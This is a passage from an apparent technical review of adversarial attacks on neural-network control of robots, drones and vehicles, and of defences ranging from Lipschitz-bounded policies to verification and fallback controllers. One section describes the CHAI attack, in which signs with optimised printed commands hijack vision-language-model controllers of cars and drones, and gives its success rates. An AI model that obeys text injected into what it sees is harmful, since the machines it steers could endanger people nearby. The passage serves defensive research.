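Han and colleagues also put a printed patch in front of a real robot arm that was moving a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. They report no trial counts, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the attack works.

The robot arm example shows how a feedback loop can hold a machine still. Once the arm stops, nothing in the scene moves, so the next image is almost identical and the network again commands no movement. On a drone, each wrong command brings the umbrella closer and changes the next image, and the loop maintains the error as the drone moves towards a collision.

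LIBERO would count the frozen arm as a failure, just as it would an arm that knocked a pan off a stove or one that was too slow to finish within the task's step limit. A policy with 0% success may therefore be dangerous, or it may be harmless, for example if it only stops the arm as an emergency stop would. All three patch studies mainly report rates of success and failure, not collisions or contact forces, so their results are weak evidence of how often a patch would injure someone.

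Errors that build up over a long task complicate the measure further. Using a patch computed from only ten frames, Wang and colleagues recorded failure in 71% of the long tasks but 33% of the spatial ones. They suggest that short, tightly constrained movements let the policy correct small deviations before the task ends. Compounding errors could also make long tasks easier to disrupt, but these tasks are harder even without a patch. In Han and colleagues' unpatched tests, OpenVLA failed 46% of the long tasks and 15% of the spatial ones.

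A better measure of safety is whether the attacker can choose the motion. Han and colleagues made the real arm freeze, and also made it move forward when it should not have. An attacker who can make an arm move forward at a chosen moment is a more serious threat than one who can only make it fail its task, but how serious depends on the arm's speed, its force limits and who is nearby. *FlyTrap* measures a more meaningful outcome, the distance between the drone and a person. Its two small drones crashed in 14 of 20 flights. The victim is not obvious, though, because the person under the umbrella may be defending themselves against a stalker's drone.

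### Signs that the network obeys

Some robots use a large vision-language model to choose what to do, in words, before a conventional controller acts on the decision. Such a model can read text in its camera images, so *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) attacks it by putting signs with short commands in the camera's view. Any passer-by can read the signs, and the attack exploits their meaning rather than a small perturbation. The attacker needs only the model's outputs, not its weights.

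A sign's appearance also affects whether the attack works. In one street scene, a driving system built on GPT-4o stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed", but drove on when the researchers changed the sign's colours and kept the word. They therefore optimised the wording, colour, size and position together, over many images of a scene. The resulting signs worked in up to 81.8% of tests on the driving system and in at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle.

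Burbano and colleagues give a success rate of up to 72.8% for attacks on a drone that had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports 68.1% for this task and 92% in a closed-loop flight simulator. The loop could well have helped the attacker, since a descending drone sees the sign grow larger and reads it again on the way down. But the simulator may also have shown the drone easier scenes, and the difference between 68.1% and 92% is not enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

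## Ways to limit the damage, and what they guarantee

A misleading image can hurt someone only after its effects pass through the network, the controller and the moving machine, and engineers can intervene at each stage. They can make the network less sensitive to perturbations, design the controller to tolerate perception errors, prove limits on the behavior of the whole feedback loop, or add safeguards that do not depend on the network. Each method relies on assumptions, and its guarantee does not hold against an attacker who violates them.

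### Policies with limited sensitivity

Designers can build a policy network whose Lipschitz constant never exceeds a limit γ, whatever weights it learns. The best-known method, spectral normalisation, rescales each layer so that it cannot enlarge a change in its input, then scales the whole network by γ. The changes that one layer shrinks least are rarely those that the next layer shrinks least, so the network is usually far less sensitive than γ allows and less responsive than it needs to be. A newer design, the Sandwich layer, accounts for the nonlinear functions between the weights and loses less of the allowed sensitivity.

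In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) tested these designs on a simulated pendulum that the policy has to swing upright. When measurements are exact, the best policy switches abruptly between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other, so a small measurement error near a switching point reverses the torque. A Sandwich policy with γ = 4 changed its torque more smoothly but earned slightly less reward (−157 instead of −153, where zero is perfect). Under an attack of Euclidean length 0.11 on the measurements, the unconstrained policy could not keep the pendulum upright, while the bounded one held it with small oscillations. A delay of a tenth of a second also made the unconstrained policy fail, but not the bounded one.

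A bound of γ = 3 made the pendulum policies worse. The one-state plant from earlier shows why a limit can be too strict. Its deviations grow by 20% per frame, so a controller with a gain below 0.2 can't stabilise it, and training can't fix a policy whose Lipschitz constant is that low. Even above this minimum, a Lipschitz bound limits only how much a perturbation can change a single action, and the plant can still drift far over many actions. The weak controller (k = 0.25) is less sensitive than the strong one (k = 0.7) but does much worse under a persistent error.

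Barbara and colleagues also trained policies to play Pong from images. An ordinary network lost under very light random noise and under almost imperceptible perturbations. A Sandwich policy with γ = 10 lost only under noise heavy enough to trouble a human player, or under structured attacks that hid the puck and made the opponent's paddle appear to move. No policy that used spectral normalisation with γ of 20 or less learned to win.

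These gains were measured in experiments, and the proven guarantee is much weaker for images. Changing every value in a CIFAR-sized image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.7, so γ = 10 still allows the outputs to move by up to 17. The policies also resisted attacks limited by the largest change per pixel, but this resistance does not follow from the bound, and a better attack might do more damage.

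*Neural-ESO* shows the effects of too little and too much sensitivity on a real drone. Air pushed down by the propellers disturbs a drone close to the ground, and a small network predicts this disturbance so that the controller can cancel it. The paper reports the average height error after landing for the network trained with each of four Lipschitz limits.

| Lipschitz limit | Flat ground, as in training | Beside a slope, absent from training |
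|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.73 cm (standard deviation 2.42) | 1.69 cm (2.01) |
| 0.5 | 0.71 cm (0.11) | 0.63 cm (0.12) |
| 1.0 | 0.37 cm (0.12) | 1.53 cm (2.07) |
| 2.0 | 1.43 cm (2.11) | 2.59 cm (2.49) |

The lowest limit kept the network from learning the disturbance, and the highest left it too sensitive to noise. The setting that worked best on familiar ground did not work best beside the slope. The paper's main landing comparisons used only five trials each, and the larger averages have standard deviations as large as the averages themselves, so those averages are rough. The table covers natural disturbances and unfamiliar conditions, but no attacks on the drone.

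### Policies trained against an adversary

Adversarial training, used for classifiers, can also be applied to policies, where the attack is spread over time. Training alternates between updating an adversary to mislead a fixed policy and updating the policy to perform well against the fixed adversary. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained policies this way, using the learned adversaries from their walking-robot experiments.

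The adversary has to plan because training with random noise gives no reason to prefer either the weak or the strong controller. Random errors of 0.1 leave the one-state plant with the same typical deviation under both. An adversary that keeps pushing in one direction quickly shows that the weak controller is worse against sustained errors. Training against this adversary would raise the gain to 1.2, where the worst deviation is 0.12, the lowest that any controller can achieve against errors of this size. But the typical deviation under random errors would rise from 0.08 to 0.12.

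But the result depends on real conditions matching those in training. If the real camera delivers its images one frame late, a gain of 1.2 makes deviations grow by about 10% per frame even without an attacker, while the strong controller would have remained stable.

Barbara and colleagues likewise say that adversarial training works well when later perturbations resemble those in training, but that a new kind of attack can still make the policy fail. Adversarial training therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy will withstand untried attacks.

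### A controller that allows for perception errors

Dean and colleagues leave the perception network unchanged and treat it as a sensor with a known error limit. Their small-gain condition relies on perception being accurate while the plant stays near states in the training data, and on that accuracy keeping the plant near those states.

The procedure starts with the perception error at each training state. The researchers then collect more images around these states and record how fast the error grows with distance, which gives the slope S. At a distance s from a training state with error R₀, the error is at most R₀ + S·s, provided that s is no more than a radius r within which they have checked the slope. A controller with error gain G then keeps the plant within

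(D + G·R₀) / (1 − S·G)

of the training states, where D is how far it would stray with perfect perception. The guarantee holds only if this distance is no greater than r.

The strong controller has G = 1.4. If S = 0.3, R₀ = 0.05, r = 0.3 and D = 0, the plant stays within 0.12 of its target. If an attacker can add 0.05 to the perception error, the limit rises to 0.24, which is still inside the checked range. If the attacker can add 0.1, the formula gives 0.36, which is outside that range. The plant may then reach states where nobody has measured the slope, so the proof fails and 0.36 isn't a valid limit.

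The number of samples needed to check a wider range grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten grid steps per radius, each training state needs about 100 extra samples for two state variables and a million for six. Even then, the steepest slope might lie between samples, and the researchers need an assumption about the error's smoothness to rule that out. In the CARLA driving tests, the perception network needed about 30,000 training images for a single reference path.

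The theory also assumes a linear plant with known equations and a fixed, smooth relation between the state and the camera image. A shadow or a printed pattern breaks that relation because two images from the same position then differ. Dean and colleagues note that the analysis extends to image noise if the perception network's response to it is bounded. For an adversarial perturbation, an engineer would therefore need a proven limit on that response, as in the example, not just a good test score.

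Dean and others later combined uncertain state estimates with barrier functions, and *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* uses this method as one part of its control system. A barrier function is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge, and the controller may choose only actions that keep it from falling below zero. In the robust version, an action must meet this condition for every state compatible with the estimate. This method directly protects a boundary, such as the edge of a lane, but it still needs a valid upper limit on the estimate's error.

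### Lyapunov functions checked by a verifier

For a complicated plant, researchers can train a second network, often together with the controller, to serve as the Lyapunov function V, the energy-like measure of deviation that must keep decreasing. A verifier then searches a whole region for a violation, because testing only sampled states could miss a small area between them where V increases. If the verifier finds a violation, the training program adds that state to the data and repeats the process. If it proves there is none, the plant returns to its target from every starting state in any set {V < c} that lies within the checked region.

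Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) make this check exact in *Hyperlyve*. A ReLU network divides its input space into a huge number of flat-sided regions and is linear on each. Their program lists these regions in parallel and tests each one against the plant's true equations. They also proved that verifying Lyapunov functions of this type is co-NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

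Faster methods calculate guaranteed ranges for the outputs of each layer. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports checks 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, a widely used exact-style solver. According to *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026), these methods also scale better than exact ones to large state spaces and deeper networks. However, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that simple interval bounds are often too loose to prove anything over a large region, and tightens them by also bounding the network's slope and curvature.

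The plants in these proofs are small. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used dReal to certify a controller that holds an iron ball in a magnetic field, a system with three state variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a drone that moves in a vertical plane, but a shallow ReLU network replaces its equations of motion. A proof about that network applies to a real drone only if someone also bounds the difference between the network and the drone's actual motion.

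A basic Lyapunov proof assumes that the controller receives the true state. To cover an attack, the proof must also allow for the worst perception error, as the ultimate bounds described earlier do.

### One method, step by step

In 2019, Wang, Weng and Daniel published a method that searches for a set of states the plant can never leave, even if an attacker indefinitely adds an error of limited size to every measurement. It combines a network verifier, which bounds the policy's output over a range of inputs, with robust control theory, which bounds the plant's response to those outputs.

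The one-state plant is enough to follow the calculation. Suppose that the attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.1 and that the network's policy is

u = −0.7y + π₀(y)

where y is the measurement and π₀ is whatever remains after taking out a stabilising linear part. Suppose also that π₀ rises with a slope of 0.6 near zero and levels off at 0.03. The linear part leaves half of each deviation per frame. Adding up the effects of all past errors, the largest deviation is at most 0.14 + 2p, where p is the largest size of π₀ over the measurements that can occur. The largest measurement is at most 0.1 more, or 0.24 + 2p.

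The value of p and the range of measurements depend on each other, so the algorithm guesses a range and then enlarges it.

1. It starts with a range of zero, where π₀ is zero. The formula gives measurements of up to 0.24, so the guess was too small.
2. The verifier examines all measurements up to 0.24 and finds p = 0.03. The formula now gives 0.30, which is still outside the range.
3. The verifier examines all measurements up to 0.30 and again finds p = 0.03. The formula gives 0.30 once more. The range now contains everything it can produce, so the proof is complete, and the deviation never exceeds 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20.

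The real algorithm enlarges each guess slightly to avoid rounding problems. If the range grows past the user's safety limit, the algorithm stops without a certificate. This does not prove the plant is unsafe, because the bounds may be too loose.

A Lipschitz test would have failed here because the remainder's slope of 0.6 exceeds the limit of 0.5 calculated earlier for this linear part, even though the remainder's output never exceeds 0.03. The method proves that the state stays bounded, but not that it returns to the target. In this example, the network's total response near the target is only −0.1 times the measurement, so small deviations grow by 10% per frame. Without an attacker, the plant would settle 0.06 to one side of its target.

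Since the verifier needs only the range of the output, the method also covers policies that jump between discrete actions, for which no Lipschitz constant exists. In the cart-pole study, Wang, Weng and Daniel also applied it to a model learned from simulated runs. After 100 runs of 30 steps, the certified attack sizes were close to those for the true linearised model. However, this part of the guarantee is statistical, because they estimated the learned model's error by resampling the data. The policy had 16 units in each hidden layer and received measurements, not images.

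### Larger networks, but still few state variables

Verifiers can now handle far deeper networks. In September 2026, Wang, Seiler and colleagues used a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory to analyse a network of 5,000 layers with 50 units each, connected to a linear plant with five state variables. Their analysis is incremental, which means it compares two runs of the same system. It puts an upper bound on how much a difference in disturbances can change the outcome, and proves that without disturbances, two runs from different starting points approach each other.

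The full analysis runs out of memory at that depth, so they summarise the early layers with a fast Lipschitz calculation and describe in detail only how the last two layers interact with the plant. For the 5,000-layer network, this method gave a disturbance gain of at most 7.72, compared with 10.29 from the best small-gain test. In their spacecraft docking example, with four state variables and two hidden layers of 256 units, the bound was 1.23, close to the full analysis's 1.15.

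The gain concerns the combined size of a disturbance over the whole run, so a single deviation can exceed the average it implies. Two runs can also approach each other without approaching the target, and the researchers give a counterexample in which they never settle. In the docking example, the disturbance was in the thrust, and the network received the exact state. Depth is no longer the main obstacle for linear plants of this size, but that conclusion does not extend to inputs with hundreds of thousands of pixel values.

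### Why cameras are hard to cover

Reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every state the plant could occupy after one step, then repeats the calculation from that set. If none of the sets touches an obstacle, the plant is safe for the period analysed. Each set is slightly too large, and the excess accumulates, so a long analysis can fail to prove that a safe plant is safe. Bak and Tran's search for aircraft collisions worked backwards from the collision.

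When the control loop includes a camera, the verifier also needs the set of images that each set of states can produce. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that a real camera provides no exact mapping from states to images. Nobody has exact equations for details such as streets, shadows and rain, so researchers train an image-generating network to stand in for the camera and verify the loop with that network in it.

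Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, built such a generator with two kinds of input. The plant's state sets the geometry of the scene, and a few physical quantities, such as the lighting, set its appearance. Each quantity has a stated range, so a proof covers a known set of conditions. Earlier generators used random numbers with no physical meaning, which made it unclear what conditions a proof covered.

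The verification divides the starting states into small cells and simulates many runs from each to look for a failure. For cells where it finds none, it calculates reachable sets, splits the cells whose sets are too loose, and analyses several steps together to track how they depend on each other. As a last resort, it also calculates backwards from the unsafe states until it meets the forward calculation.

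The procedure settles a cell by either proving it safe or marking it unsafe because it contains a failure, so the share of cells settled counts both outcomes. On an emergency-braking task with greyscale images from an older generator, it settled every cell, whereas the best previous verifier had left 38% of the state space undecided. With colour images from the new generator, a version for which nobody had reported results before, it settled more than 80%.

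The result is an advance, but the proof covers only generated images. It applies to real roads only to the extent that the generator reproduces what a camera would record. The proof also does not cover stickers or pixel perturbations, because they fall outside its range of lighting and similar conditions. A verifier could in principle allow for a bounded perturbation of every generated image, but the reachable sets would grow faster, and the verifier would probably leave more cells undecided.

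### Independent sensors and consistency checks

If no proof covers the camera, the machine can compare its readings with another sensor's. With two sensors it can detect a disagreement, and with three it can take a majority vote, so an attacker has to mislead at least two. The benefit depends on the sensors failing independently. Two sensors that each fail once in 1,000 uses fail together once in a million if their failures are independent, but about once in 10,000 if a tenth of the failures have a shared cause.

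Perturbations that transfer are one such cause, so a second camera adds less protection if its network is similar to the first's. Shared software is another, as with the Toyota's lane-departure warning. Even different physical sensors can fail together if the software that combines them relies on the wrong one. The striped patterns that misled stereo cameras also affected a system that used laser measurements.

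A consistency check raises an alarm when a reading differs too much from the plant's predicted motion, but its threshold is hard to choose. In the one-state plant, where gusts of about 0.01 disturb the readings, a threshold of 0.03 raises a false alarm roughly every 37 seconds at ten frames per second, while a threshold of 0.05 raises one every two days. An attacker who keeps each discrepancy just under 0.05 can, within six frames, push the plant beyond 0.3, where its actuator is too weak to bring it back. A threshold of 0.03 delays this by one frame.

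A check that adds up discrepancies over time would detect that attack, but not the false state described earlier. The best defense against a false state is a separate sensor that the attacker cannot reach and that measures the unstable part of the motion.

### Slower machines

Driving slowly helps against many attacks. In the stop-sign simulations, a slower car was harder to fool because it could start braking closer to the sign.

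Slowing down helps less with steering. If the steering angle can change only at a fixed rate, the lane-keeping equations imply that halving the speed increases the time to drift out of the lane from 0.9 seconds to about 1.4 seconds. That is still less than the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues allowed for a driver to react. A speed limit doesn't help a balancing pendulum, because the controller can't set how fast it falls, and when an attack triggers emergency braking, slowing down is itself the hazard. Limits on the actuators have a similar drawback, because they weaken corrections as well as errors.

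### A simpler controller that takes over

A fallback controller replaces the network when an alarm goes off. It might stop a car without a camera, using only wheel-speed and inertial sensors. It has to take over while the machine can still recover, and the one-state plant shows how short that time can be.

Suppose that the misled network pushes the plant away from its target with the full action of 0.06 until the fallback takes control. A deviation x then becomes 1.2x + 0.06 in the next frame. If the takeover needs n frames after the alarm, the alarm has to sound while the deviation is still below

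0.6 / 1.2ⁿ − 0.3

This threshold is 0.20 if the takeover takes one frame, 0.12 for two frames and 0.05 for three. If it takes four frames, or 0.4 seconds, no threshold is low enough, because the network can push the plant past 0.3 before the fallback acts, even when the plant starts at the target. If the fallback's sensor can be wrong by 0.02, the threshold for a three-frame takeover drops to about 0.03. Ordinary gusts would push the plant past that in roughly one frame in 50, even with the strong controller.

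A fallback therefore needs a sensor unaffected by the attack, a fast alarm, enough actuator force, and a known region of states from which it can recover. A Lyapunov certificate can provide that region. Today's verifiers work best on simple controllers for plants with a few measured state variables, so certifying the fallback is more realistic than certifying a camera network. The proof would still depend on the fallback's sensors and on the model of the plant.

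Another arrangement avoids the takeover by running a conventional method alongside the network all the time. In *Neural-ESO*, an observer compares the drone's motion with the equations of motion and corrects the network's prediction errors. In tests of fast flight near the ground, where turbulence differed greatly from the training data, the average height error was 5.47 cm with the network alone, 4.09 cm with both, and 1.91 cm with the observer alone. The observer therefore reduced the damage from a bad network but did not remove it. After the network was retrained on 30 seconds of the new flight data, the combination had the lowest error, 0.89 cm. An attacker who falsified the position measurements would mislead both parts, since both use them.

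A fallback also gives an attacker a new target. If its only safe action is to stop the car, an attacker who wants the car to stop in traffic only has to set off the alarm, not control the network's output.
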